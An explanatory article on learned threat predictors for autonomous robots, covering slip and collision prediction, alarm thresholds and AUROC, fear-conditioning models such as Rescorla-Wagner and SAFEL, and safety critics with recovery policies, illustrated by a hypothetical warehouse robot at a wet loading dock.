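# Learned threat prediction in autonomous robots and how it fails

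## What a learned threat predictor does in a robot

A threat predictor is a learned function that estimates, from what a robot senses or plans to do, how likely harm or failure is to follow. It outputs a number called the threat score. When the score exceeds a limit called the alarm threshold, other software makes the robot stop, slow down, change course or ask a person for help. Engineers usually build the predictor by training a neural network on records of earlier runs, including some that ended badly. Researchers sometimes call the signal "fear" because animal learning inspired part of the work, but the term does not imply that the robot feels anything.

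Kahn, Abbeel and Levine built two simple threat predictors at Berkeley. For *BADGR* (2020), they collected 42 hours of driving from a small wheeled robot under random steering commands. Software labeled collisions and bumpy stretches in the recordings using data from a laser rangefinder and motion sensors, and a network learned to predict those events from a camera image and a list of upcoming commands. For *LaND* (2020), a person walked behind a sidewalk robot with a remote control and took over whenever it hit something or strayed into the street or a driveway, and a network learned to predict the takeovers.

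### A slip at the loading dock

A hypothetical robot carries parcels around a warehouse. One morning it drives towards the loading dock at 1.5 metres per second, passes a yellow warning sign, brakes for a pallet, slides on wet concrete and hits the pallet. The sign is the cue, the signal a predictor could use to foresee trouble next time. The context is the cue's background: the dock, the morning light, the cleaning shift and the errand. The harm is the collision. *Online Learning Based Mobile Robot Controller Adaptation for Slip Reduction* (2023) lists collisions, unstable motion and poor manoeuvrability among the possible results of excessive slip. The next time the robot detects such a sign, it could stop, pass slowly, take another aisle or ask the dock staff to check the floor.

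The sign does not make the floor slippery. Somebody may leave it on dry concrete, or mop without putting it out. A network trained on this one accident could learn to rely on the yellow plastic, the sheen of the concrete, the dock door or the time of day, and a single example is not enough to determine which.

The robot also needs a way to detect that it has slipped. In *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction*, Komarraju, Pearson and colleagues (2026) measured slip as the difference between the speed implied by the wheels and the speed of the body, $v_{\text{rel}} = v_{\text{odom}} - v_{\text{body}}$. They drove a robot back and forth over five floors, and the body lagged the wheels longest on soap and least on carpet. They measured body speed with motion-capture cameras, which few warehouses have. *Fully Proprioceptive Slip-Velocity-Aware State Estimation for Mobile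 Robots via Invariant Kalman Filtering* (2022) notes that true slip values are hard to obtain and that labelling slips by hand is laborious and error-prone.

A slip measurement comes too late to help on the same patch of floor, but it can be used to label the camera frames that came before the slide. A network can then learn from these labels to recognize similar floor from a distance. *Receding horizon estimation and control with structured noise blocking* (2018) describes slip models of this kind, which learn from earlier drives and predict slip remotely from visual information.

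### What fixed limits leave out

Robots already have safety rules that don't require training. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, summarises the rules in the ISO standards for industrial robots. A robot near people keeps a protective distance that allows for its motion, reaction time and stopping time, or it limits the force of any contact. An inspector can check these limits, and they work from the first day without any accidents to learn from.

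The weak point on a wet floor is the stopping time. At the limit of grip, a vehicle's braking distance is $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $v$ is speed, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. At 1.5 metres per second, this is about 0.19 metres on dry concrete and 0.76 metres on wet concrete, using illustrative values of $\mu = 0.6$ and $\mu = 0.15$. Komarraju and colleagues point out that operators rarely know the friction coefficient in advance and that cleaning or contamination changes it. If an engineer assumed the worst floor everywhere, the robot would always have to move very slowly. A force limit makes a collision gentler but doesn't stop the robot from sliding.

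Rules that rely on shape alone can also treat passable terrain as impassable. *BADGR* gives the example of tall grass, which a rangefinder registers as an obstacle, so a robot that follows the geometry avoids a field it could have driven through.

Where engineers can name a cue, they should probably write a fixed rule for it, such as "slow down at yellow signs". Learning is useful for cues that nobody thought to list, such as a dripping trailer or a hose across the floor. In *BADGR*, Kahn and colleagues assume that the robot can learn only about events that it has experienced and can measure with its own sensors, and that experiencing those events is acceptable. Denting a pallet may be acceptable, but crushing a foot is not, so the distance and force limits have to stay in place underneath the predictor.

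### From camera image to brakes

In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) write a robot's motion as $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$. Here $x_k$ is the state, meaning the quantities that determine what can happen next, such as position and speed; $u_k$ is the command; and $w_k$ is random disturbance. A policy is the rule that turns states into commands, and safety constraints specify the states and commands that the robot must avoid. Brunke and colleagues split $f$ into a part that engineers know beforehand and a part that the robot must learn from data. When the robot next approaches the dock, the grip of this particular floor is in the part it must learn.

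In practice the robot has to estimate the state from only a camera frame, wheel speeds and some motion-sensor readings. The first learned component is the vision network, which turns pixels into usable features. The policy, which may also be a trained network, then proposes a command, such as continuing at 1.5 metres per second.

The threat predictor scores that proposal. The *LaND* network takes the current image $o_t$ and the next $H$ steering commands and returns $H$ probabilities of a takeover:

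$$f_\theta(o_t, a_{t:t+H}) \rightarrow \hat{d}_{t:t+H}$$

The commands are an important input because danger depends on what the robot is about to do. The dock robot's predictor would need the planned speed, since a wet floor poses little threat when the robot is moving very slowly.

Kahn and colleagues labelled each recorded moment by whether the human had taken over, and trained the network to predict that label. Takeovers were rare (1,926 in 17.4 kilometres of sidewalk), so the team made half of the sequences in every training batch end in one. This gave the network many examples of takeovers, but its outputs may no longer match how often takeovers happen on a real sidewalk. That is one reason not to read a threat score as a probability without a separate calibration step.

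The next step is to set the threshold. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a paper on robot arms, sets it at the score that produces false alarms in a fixed small fraction of successful runs. The monitor raises an alarm only when the score stays above the threshold for several frames in a row, so a single noisy frame does not stop the arm. This step also uses recorded experience, but only to set the threshold.

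An alarm has no effect by itself, so Gao and colleagues insist on a component with the authority to intervene, such as a safety filter, which checks each proposed command and modifies or replaces the unsafe ones. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) asks designers to specify in advance the assumption to watch, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who confirms or resolves the event. For the dock robot, the assumption might be that the tyres grip the floor. A score would arrive ten times a second, and three in a row above 0.7 would trigger the alarm. The robot would then slow to 0.3 metres per second within half a second, and the dock supervisor would resolve the event by declaring the floor dry.

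*LaND*'s planner tries out 8,192 command sequences in the model, shifts its plan towards those with the lowest predicted risk of a takeover, executes the first command and starts again. The predicted risk therefore affects the robot's path continuously, with no threshold that sets off an alarm.

### Harm, failure and unfamiliarity

People in this field constantly confuse predicting harm, predicting task failure, and detecting input that is unlike the training data. At the loading dock, any one of these can occur without the other two.

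| What happens at the dock | Harm? | Task failure? | Unfamiliar input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot skids, dents a pallet and still delivers on time | Yes | No | No |
| The shutter stays closed and the robot waits until the delivery slot has passed | No | Yes | No |
| Staff have painted the floor green and the robot crosses it without trouble | No | No | Yes |
| A thin film of oil on ordinary-looking concrete sends the robot into the wall, parcel and all | Yes | Yes | Not to the camera |

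Measurements also show a large gap between harm and failure. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) scored simulated robot arms on both task success and compliance with safety rules. The arms ran vision-language-action (VLA) models, large networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. Fifteen tabletop policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time broke a rule in 18–28% of their runs, and in a kitchen benchmark 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one. Some of the rules are strict (nudging a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres counts), so these are rates of rule-breaking, not injury. *SafeStage* (2026), which used different tasks and rules, reports an even wider gap, with 69.98% of one policy's successful runs unsafe.

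People most often substitute unfamiliarity for the other two questions. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) notes that authors use "anomaly", "novelty", "outlier" and "out-of-distribution" detection for much the same thing, a check on whether an input differs from the training data. *RAFAIL* (2026) describes a family of failure detectors that look for unfamiliar situations, based on the intuition that policies tend to fail in them. These detectors are attractive in practice because they can train on successful runs alone, so collecting data doesn't require crashing a robot.

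Unfamiliarity is only a partial guide to failure. *RoboMD* (2024) notes that not every unfamiliar input leads to failure and that many failures occur well inside the training distribution. *SAFE* (2025) considers it too restrictive to treat every unseen scenario as a failure for general-purpose VLA models, which may meet new tasks all the time. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EqC*, therefore label runs strictly by outcome, so a strange-looking run that succeeds is labeled as needing no alarm. As a compromise, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm only when the observation looks unfamiliar and the policy's actions are uncertain. It still predicted 91% of failures, though the study suggests raising an alarm on either signal where a failure could endanger people.

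The harm a perception error is likely to cause depends on what the robot missed. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) gives the example that missing a nearby tree is much more likely to end in a collision than missing an unfamiliar breed of bird far away. The dock robot's predictor needs to predict harm, so its training labels have to record harm. If the labels recorded late deliveries, even a good network would learn to predict late deliveries instead.

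### Counting errors, and what AUROC leaves out

A false alarm is an alarm in a situation that would have ended without harm or failure. A missed threat is harm or failure that occurs without a timely alarm. False alarms are hard to count because the robot's response can change the outcome. If the robot slows at the sign and nothing happens, the floor may have been dry, or slowing down may have prevented a slide. Gao and colleagues point out that an alarm isn't false just because an intervention prevented the failure. Counting false alarms therefore requires independent evidence, which at the dock would mean having someone check the floor.

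Lead time is the interval between an alarm and the harm or failure it predicts. At 1.5 metres per second on the slippery floor described above, braking alone takes about a second, so an alarm half a second before the robot reaches the pallet comes too late for it to stop. *ReAP* (2026) shows robot-arm runs in which a predictor raises its alarm before a failure detector does, including one where a cloth slips out of a gripper. These are selected examples and don't show how often the predictor is earlier, but they illustrate why it is useful to predict a failure instead of just recognising it.

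Papers commonly summarize a predictor's performance with one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. Suppose a robot approaches its dock seven times at full speed. The predictor gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to the three approaches that end in a slide, and 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the four that end safely. The slide has the higher score in eleven of the twelve possible pairs of one slide and one safe approach, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. If the robot stops whenever the score exceeds 0.65, it catches two slides and has no false alarms. With a threshold of 0.35, it catches all three and stops once unnecessarily. With a threshold of 0.95, it never stops. The AUROC is 0.92 in all three cases because it doesn't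 depend on the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues tested their monitor on simulated arm tasks. One configuration, which raised an alarm only after twelve high scores in a row, reached an AUROC of 0.9274. One threshold caught 78.4% of the failed runs and gave false alarms in 8.4% of the successful ones. Applied to the same scores, another threshold caught 87.5% of the failures but gave false alarms in 18.3% of the successful runs. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a needless stop and a missed failure each do, and on how common danger is.

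AUROC can also hide the effect of a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or calibrated a predictor and those in which the robot uses it. If the dock lighting changes and every score rises by 0.3, the ranking stays the same, and so does the AUROC. But a threshold of 0.35 would now set off an alarm on all seven approaches.

### The link to conditioning

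The yellow sign resembles the cue in a conditioning experiment, in which a neutral cue paired with harm comes to evoke a defensive response. *From Biological Synapses to "Intelligent" Robots* (Dresp-Langley, 2022) describes such an experiment with fruit flies. Experimenters present one odour together with an electric shock and another odour alone, and the flies afterwards avoid the odour that came with the shock. If the experimenters then present that odour repeatedly without the shock, the avoidance declines, which researchers call extinction, though the response can come back later. In the warehouse, the sign corresponds to the odour, the slide to the shock and braking to the avoidance. Unlike a fly, however, a robot with fixed network weights doesn't learn from new encounters with the cue, so it can pass a hundred signs on dry concrete and brake just as hard at the next one, until somebody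 retrains it or gives it a rule for learning while it operates.

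## Controllers modelled on fear conditioning

A robot that keeps learning at work needs a rule for how far to change its predictions after each encounter with a cue. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published such a rule in 1972, to describe how animals learn from pairings like the odour and the shock. Each cue $i$ has an associative strength $V_i$, and the animal's prediction is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. After every trial, each of those cues changes by

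$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i \beta \Big(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\Big)$$

where $\lambda$ is the harm received, $\alpha_i$ reflects how noticeable the cue is, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly this kind of harm drives learning. The bracket is the gap between the harm received and the total harm predicted.

Suppose the dock robot's threat predictor followed this rule, with the yellow sign as its only cue, a slide counting as 1 and a combined learning rate $\alpha\beta$ of 0.3. The first slide raises the sign's strength from 0 to 0.30. The second adds 30% of the remaining gap of 0.70, bringing the strength to 0.51, and the third brings it to 0.657. Each slide adds less than the one before because the robot already predicted more of it, and after ten slides the strength is about 0.97. When the sign appears on a dry floor, the gap is negative and the strength falls.

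The sum in the bracket matters when there are two cues. If the sign and a wet sheen on the concrete always appear together and are learned at the same rate, three slides leave each with a strength of 0.468, for a combined prediction of 0.936. If a cleaner then forgets to put the sign out, the sheen alone produces less than half the prediction it should. The order of learning can make this worse. If the sign had already reached a strength near 1 before the camera first picked up a sheen, there would be almost no gap left to learn from, and the sheen's strength would stay near zero. Psychologists call this blocking, and it would make the dock robot ignore the water itself.

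### Carrying the warning back in time

The Rescorla-Wagner rule updates once per trial and has no term for the timing of events within a trial. A sign two seconds before the slide gets the same credit as a sign two minutes before it. The rule can therefore predict that a slide will come on this trip but not how soon, which a robot needs to predict in order to brake in time.

Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, breaks the trial into moments. It compares the prediction at one moment with what follows at the next:

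$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Here $s_t$ is the robot's situation at time $t$, $r_{t+1}$ is any harm in the next moment, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts distant harm. A situation comes to predict harm more strongly when harm follows it and, because of the term $V(s_{t+1})$, also when the next situation already predicts harm.

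Suppose the robot passes the sign, then reaches the point where its camera picks up the sheen, then slides, with $\alpha$ = 0.3 and $\gamma$ = 1. After the first run, the threat prediction is 0.30 for the sheen and still 0 for the sign, because the sheen did not yet predict harm when the robot passed the sign. On the second run, the sign gains 30% of the sheen's 0.30, which is 0.09, while the sheen rises to 0.51. The sign and the sheen reach 0.216 and 0.657 after the third run, and 0.85 and 0.97 after the tenth. The warning has moved back to the earlier cue, which gives the robot more time to brake, but the robot has slid ten times in the process.

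The method works only if the robot can recognise each situation between the cue and the threat. Once the robot has passed the sign, the aisle ahead may look like any other aisle. If the robot's state contains no trace of the sign, the robot learns to associate the threat with ordinary aisles instead, and the threat score rises everywhere. The designer therefore has to add memory, which can be a fading record of recent cues (an eligibility trace), a recurrent network whose activity outlasts its input, or a fixed window of recent sensor readings.

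### Borrowing from the amygdala

Some engineers have copied the brain's layout as well as its learning rule. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux proposed that sensory signals reach the amygdala, a brain region central to fear learning, by two routes. A short route through the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, quickly delivers a crude signal, and a longer route through the cortex delivers a more detailed one later. Under this proposal, a driver might brake at a yellow blur using the short route, then read the sign using the longer one.

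Jan Morén and Christian Balkenius built an influential model on this layout in 2001. *A Situation-Aware Fear Learning (SAFEL) Model for Robots* (Rizzi Raymundo, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a set of connected neural networks named after the thalamus, the sensory cortex, the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex. The amygdala network learns to predict harm by increasing its weight for cue $i$ by $\alpha S_i \max(0, R - \sum_j A_j)$, where $S_i$ is the intensity of the cue, $R$ is the harm signal and $\sum_j A_j$ is what the network already predicts. This is the Rescorla-Wagner prediction error with a floor at zero, so the weight can rise but never fall. The orbitofrontal network inhibits predictions that no longer hold. *An Architecture for Emotional and Context-Aware Associative Learning for Robot Companions* (Rizzi Raymundo, Johnson and Vargas, 2015) gives the hypothetical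 example of a robot vacuum cleaner with such a system that avoids a spot after getting tangled in computer cables there a few times.

The model reproduced basic conditioning effects, including acquisition and blocking. Morén later added a network modelled on the hippocampus, a brain region that handles context. The extended model gradually learned a harder problem, in which harm followed either of two cues alone but never both together. Simply adding cue strengths can't solve this problem, because two positive numbers don't sum to zero. Rizzi Raymundo and colleagues point out that Morén never tested whether the model could tell one cue followed by another from the same cues in reverse order.

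Most engineers adopted the simpler 2001 version. Lucas, Shahmirzadi and Sheikholeslami turned it into a general-purpose controller, and others have since applied it to washing machines, induction motors and tiny heat exchangers, often reporting better performance than conventional controllers. These are regulation problems, such as holding a motor at a set speed, so good results on them are weak evidence that the design can predict danger.

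The model in *A neurocomputational amygdala model of auditory fear conditioning* (Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter, 2012) takes sound as input, whereas most earlier models took abstract numbers. The program cuts the signal into windows of about 21 milliseconds and measures the energy in 24 frequency bands, each of which drives one input neuron. The signal then reaches the amygdala network by LeDoux's two routes. The team designed the system for the NAO, a small humanoid robot, but tested it only in simulation, using synthetic tones with added background noise measured through a NAO's microphones.

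The simulation also leaves out the delay between the routes, so both signals reach the amygdala network at the same moment. The model therefore can't show whether a quick, crude warning gains a robot useful time, which is the main reason an engineer would want two routes.

The team first played the networks 300 random tones with no harm signal, then ran 300 conditioning trials of about 85 milliseconds each. Four of these trials paired a 6 kHz tone with a harm signal that began two windows after the tone. Before conditioning, the amygdala output stayed below 0.0003 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Afterwards, the tone alone raised it to about 0.1. A single pairing produced some association, and more pairings improved it.

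Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suggest amplifying this weak response to trigger a protective behaviour. Amplification would also strengthen the responses to tones that never came with harm. The output also rose for frequencies near the trained 6 kHz, and it was higher between 5.1 and 5.5 kHz than at 6 kHz itself, because 6 kHz falls on the border between two of the 24 bands. Animals also generalise to similar sounds, and a little of this is useful because warning beeps vary. In a warehouse full of reversing forklifts, this much generalisation would cause many false alarms. The tone also preceded the harm by only about 43 milliseconds, far less warning than a vehicle needs. The dock robot would travel six centimetres in that time.

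Four years later the model had still not run on a robot. *Neurocomputational Mechanisms for Adaptive Self-Preservative Robot Behaviour*, Navarro Guerrero's thesis (2016), reports the same simulated conditioning experiment and lists a version on a humanoid robot as future work. He did use a real NAO robot elsewhere in the thesis, but in an experiment where it learned to dock at a charging station.

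### SAFEL and the cue that dropped out

SAFEL (Situation-Aware Fear Learning) addresses the order of cues over many seconds, which Morén's tests left open. It uses the simplest kind of memory, a window of recent sensor readings, and opens a new, overlapping window every few seconds. When a harmful event occurs, the software labels the last complete window before it "predictive". It labels windows that are not followed by harm "safe". This labelling needs no human help, as when a robot measures its own slips.

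The software then compresses each window by keeping only the average reading, the number of peaks, and the skewness for each sensor. Only the skewness preserves some information about the order of events, because it indicates roughly whether the signal was stronger early or late in the window. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests on these numbers, learns to separate predictive windows from safe ones. The tree starts with no examples, and the system retrains it as labels come in. The tree classifies each new window as soon as it closes, before the outcome is known.

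Rizzi Raymundo and colleagues recorded the data on a real NAO robot, using a system they had programmed to treat darkness as harmful. Before each darkening, they showed the robot a printed mark and then a human face, each for about five seconds. They also recorded sequences that ended safely, including the face before the mark, both at once, either one alone, and neither. The reversed order is a good control because a predictor that responded to the mark and the face regardless of their order would raise an alarm there too.

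The team tested SAFEL on replayed recordings rather than live on the robot. They spliced the recordings into ten sequences, each equivalent to about 4.5 hours and containing 28 darkenings. They varied the delay between the face and the darkness (5, 10 or 15 seconds), the length of the window (20, 30 or 40 seconds) and whether the data included an uninformative sound sensor. Applying every combination of these settings to each sequence gave 180 dataset samples, which are not independent trials because they all rearrange the same pool of recordings.

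The mean F-measure was 67%. This score combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that were right, with recall $R$, the share of threats that the system caught:

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A system with 67% precision and 67% recall scores 67%, but so does one that catches every threat when half of its alarms are false, and a warehouse manager would regard the two very differently. The scoring was also lenient, because it skipped the first fifth of each sequence and accepted an alarm in any of the five windows before the predictive one. Adding the useless sound sensor made no significant difference, which is encouraging because a real robot has many sensors that are irrelevant to any given threat.

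SAFEL learned slowly compared with the 2012 simulation, which needed only one pairing. In the most common pattern of results, it predicted none of the darkenings in the first third of the run, and then improved. If the darkenings were evenly spread, about nine of these harmful events passed before the first warning, and a robot would be unlikely to survive nine events as damaging as a fall down a staircase.

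The most instructive result concerns the window. These are the mean F-measures without the sound sensor:

| Window | 5-second delay | 10-second delay | 15-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 30 seconds | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 40 seconds | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.63 |

With a 15-second delay, the face appears from 20 to 15 seconds before the darkness, and the mark from 25 to 20 seconds before it. A 20-second window that ends at the darkness therefore contains the face but not the mark. Such windows are labelled "predictive", while other windows that contain only a face are labelled "safe". The tree gets contradictory examples of the same pattern, and further training cannot resolve them.

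Rizzi Raymundo and colleagues consider this the main reason for the drop at long delays. It fits the 20-second row well but can't fully explain the drop, because the 40-second window had room for both cues and its score also fell to 0.63. At the shorter delays, long windows did worse than the 20-second window, probably because they take in more events unrelated to the darkness.

The same thing could easily happen at the dock. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 30 metres in 20 seconds. If the cleaners put their sign at the entrance to a 40-metre aisle, the sign drops out of the window before the robot reaches the water. The same happens if the sign is closer but the robot waits a while for a forklift. Rizzi Raymundo and colleagues propose adjusting the window automatically. Alternatively, the robot could store the sign on its map until it passes the spot or someone declares the floor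 dry, rather than for a fixed time.

The data were recordings, so the robot could not prevent the darkness, and the experiment did not measure protective behaviour. Rizzi Raymundo's doctoral thesis, *SAFEL* (2017), added the missing amygdala module and connected the complete system to a goalkeeper in simulated robot soccer, where its output could influence play.

### Fear from a few demonstrations

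Every design described so far has to experience a harm before it can predict it. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to give a simulated agent a warning like the one parents give children about traffic. The agent walks along a virtual pavement towards a goal, guided by what it can see. If it steps into the road, the episode ends without a penalty, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm gets no signal that the road was the problem.

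The team gave a neural network 38 short sequences in which an agent approaches the road in three steps, and 38 in which it moves in other directions. The network stores compressed versions of these examples in a memory. During training it compares the agent's last three views with what it has stored, and when the resemblance to the dangerous examples exceeds a "fear threshold", it subtracts from the agent's reward. This threshold does a different job from an alarm threshold. It doesn't stop the agent at the kerb, but it changes which behaviour the agent learns. (Other researchers have used the name "intrinsic fear" for a penalty that works in a similar way.)

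Each episode lasted at most 150 steps. The team trained five agents under each condition for 1,000 episodes:

| Training | Mean episode length | Highest task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fear signal | 115.1 steps | 0 |
| Fear signal from single images | 60.8 steps | 0.028 |
| Three-step sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 steps | 0.057 |
| Three-step sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 steps | 0.026 |
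| Three-step sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 steps | 0.082 |

Since the agents almost never reached the goal, episode length mostly measures how long they stayed off the road. Raising the threshold narrows the penalty from anything that vaguely resembles the demonstrations to close copies of them. Episodes were longest at the middle threshold, not at the lowest as one would expect, although the difference between those two settings is within the reported spread. At 0.95 the agents explored more and found the goal more often than at the other settings, but they ended up in the road sooner than agents with no fear signal.

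Sanchez and colleagues compare the low setting to generalised anxiety, in which people treat harmless features as signs of danger. The likeness is suggestive, but the experiment includes no comparison with human data. It does show that any such threshold involves a trade-off, which none of the tested settings balanced well. The fear signal changed how the agents wandered, but none of them learned the task. Their mean task reward was 0.001 or less under every condition, compared with about 0.77 for an existing method that starts from a good policy worked out in advance.

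The single-image version, which used only the last view from each demonstration, gave the agent a small penalty almost all the time. An agent under a constant penalty does best by ending the episode early, and the quickest way to do that is to step into the road. The signal was meant to keep the agent alive, but it roughly halved survival time. A threat score that never drops to zero has the same effect on a physical robot whenever training turns it into a penalty.

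The demonstrations are attractive for robotics because an operator could record a few dozen approaches to a kerb or loading bay, stopping short of the edge each time, without damaging anything. Nobody knows yet whether the network would recognise a different kerb, since the experiments used one simulated environment.

### What the biology adds

The learning rules can be used without the biology. With numerical inputs, the Rescorla-Wagner update is essentially the least-mean-squares rule that Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960 for adapting electronic circuits, and temporal-difference learning is standard in reinforcement learning. The anatomical names can also mislead. SAFEL's "hippocampus" is a commercial-style rule engine and its "working memory" is a decision tree. Both are sensible choices, but the names don't affect how they work.

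Biology may be more useful as a hint about which signals to keep separate. The brain appears to process reward and punishment along partly separate pathways, while most reinforcement-learning software adds them into a single number. Navarro Guerrero tested this on a simulated two-dimensional arm that learned to reach for targets. With reward alone, the average error fell within tolerance after the third training session. When he mixed punishment into the reward, it took 29 sessions. When he also gave the network a separate pain-like input, it took two, though the results were more scattered than with reward alone. The best arms under the four conditions reached fairly similar accuracy, so the benefit was mainly in speed. Still, this is a reason to give a robot's threat score its own channel instead of combining it with a general measure of how well the robot is doing.

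Engineers could also borrow the experimental method of conditioning researchers, who present cues alone, together and in reverse order until they know which one the animal relies on. At the dock, they could test the robot with the sign on dry concrete, with water but no sign, and with both at a different door. An afternoon of these tests would reveal more about what the predictor has learned than another month of ordinary deliveries, in which the sign and the water nearly always appear together.

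These experiments can't show whether any of the designs would make a robot safer. No physical robot acted on a prediction in them, so there are no counts of collisions avoided or deliveries delayed by needless stops. Harm was also unrealistically frequent. SAFEL met a darkening about every ten minutes, whereas a warehouse robot might go weeks between slides. A false-alarm rate that seems tolerable when harm occurs every ten minutes could mean that false alarms vastly outnumber correct ones when it occurs every few weeks.

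Neither the 2012 paper nor the 2016 paper compares its design with an ordinary neural network trained on the same recordings, though that is the comparison an engineer would most want. Navarro Guerrero does not claim that his designs perform better than other approaches. He writes that conventional machine learning may be the better choice for anyone who wants a cost-effective robot for a specialised job.

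## Safety critics and learned safety filters

In conventional reinforcement learning, the counterpart to these fear models is a safety critic, which learns to estimate the future risk of taking a given action in a given state. As in temporal-difference learning, it learns to give warnings earlier, but it scores actions, so a robot can compare the risk of driving on with the risk of braking before doing either.

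Let $c_t$ be 1 if the action at time $t$ causes harm and 0 if it doesn't, and let every run end at its first harm. The critic estimates the expected discounted sum of these harms:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[c_t+\gamma c_{t+1}+\gamma^2 c_{t+2}+\dots\big]$$

If $c_t=1$, the run is over and the sum is 1. If $c_t=0$, what remains is $\gamma$ times the same kind of sum, starting one step later. Combining the two cases gives a recursion:

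$$Q(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

The current risk is 1 if harm is immediate. Otherwise, it is the discounted risk of the next state, averaged over the possible next states and the actions the robot would take in them.

Suppose the dock robot is sliding towards a pallet and its third action from now will certainly end in a collision. With a discount of 0.9, that third action scores 1. The action before it causes no harm itself but leads straight to one that scores 1, so it scores 0.9. The action before that scores 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. (These figures count harm on the action that causes it. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, count it on the state that the action leads to, which turns the same three scores into 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729.)

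With a discount of 1, the critic would estimate the probability that the robot ever causes harm. With 0.9, the score also depends on how soon the harm would come, so 0.81 may mean certain harm on the third action or an 81% chance of harm on this one. The discount also limits how early the alarm can go off. If the robot decides ten times a second and its alarm threshold is 0.3, even certain harm sets off the alarm only in the last 12 steps, or about 1.2 seconds, which is barely longer than the robot needs to brake on wet concrete. A discount of 0.99 would extend this to 12 seconds, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that raising the discount too far spread high scores so widely that it became hard to tell safe states from unsafe ones.

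### Training on logged violations

Engineers train a critic on a log in which each entry records a state, an action, the next state and whether harm occurred. For each entry, the training software computes the right-hand side of the recursion as a target, then adjusts the network to bring its score closer to that target. An older copy of the network scores the next state, so that the target doesn't shift with every update.

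The log has to contain some violations, so Thananjeyan and colleagues caused them on purpose. They steered the robot at the nearest obstacle or, in a simulated task of pulling one block from a group, added noise to the controls near the blocks so that some would probably topple. The robot doesn't have to do the task well in these runs. In the block task, 1,000 logged steps were enough for good performance, and results were much worse with fewer. An operator at the dock could do something similar by driving the robot at foam pallets on a wet floor.

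A critic's scores also depend on how the robot behaves after the action being scored. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) point out that if the log comes partly from an early, random policy, even a careful action can look dangerous because reckless actions followed it. They therefore train the critic on runs in which it has already screened the actions.

To screen actions, the software samples several from the policy, discards those whose risk exceeds a limit, and picks among the rest. If none passes, it picks the least risky one. In a simulated walk past two lava pits, the agent took the long way round with a limit of 0.05 and walked straight between the pits with a limit of 0.2. A simulated four-legged robot learning to walk faster fell around 5% of the time with the critic and about three times as often without it.

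Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the risk stays below the limit, but the proof assumes that the critic is exactly right, its training data covers everything the robot later meets, a safe action always exists, and every possible step into failure is at least as likely as the limit. The experiments, all run in simulation, do not use these assumptions. An engineer could hardly check any of the assumptions for a robot working at a loading dock.

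### Handing over to a safer policy

Picking the least risky of the task policy's proposed actions doesn't help much if all of them are bad. Recovery RL adds a second policy, which learns only to reduce the critic's risk score. The task policy proposes an action, and if the action's risk score exceeds the limit, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy can then learn from the task reward alone, without a safety penalty.

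This creates a bookkeeping problem. Suppose the task policy proposes driving on and the recovery policy brakes. If the log records "braked, then stopped", the task policy never learns that its own proposal leads to a stop, and it may go on proposing the same thing. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the proposed action together with what actually happened. Without this relabelling, the system rarely completed its task. (Relabelling doesn't solve a related problem, that a filter which prevents harm also prevents the robot from collecting new examples of harm.)

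Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on a da Vinci surgical robot, which used an overhead camera to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles. The ratio of successes to violations was about three times that of the next best method, although each method had only three runs. In most of the simulated tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. So the critic had usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy had failed to prevent the violation. The researchers suggest calling a human supervisor when the critic detects danger, which would make it useful even where nobody can train a good recovery policy.

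*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) replaces the learned recovery policy of earlier work with a conservative policy that engineers prepare beforehand, in a simulator or from old data. Its critic estimates the future safety cost of handing over to this policy, and raises the estimate in poorly understood situations, where several learned models of the robot's motion disagree. The robot adds this estimate to the cost already accumulated and hands over when the total reaches a set budget.

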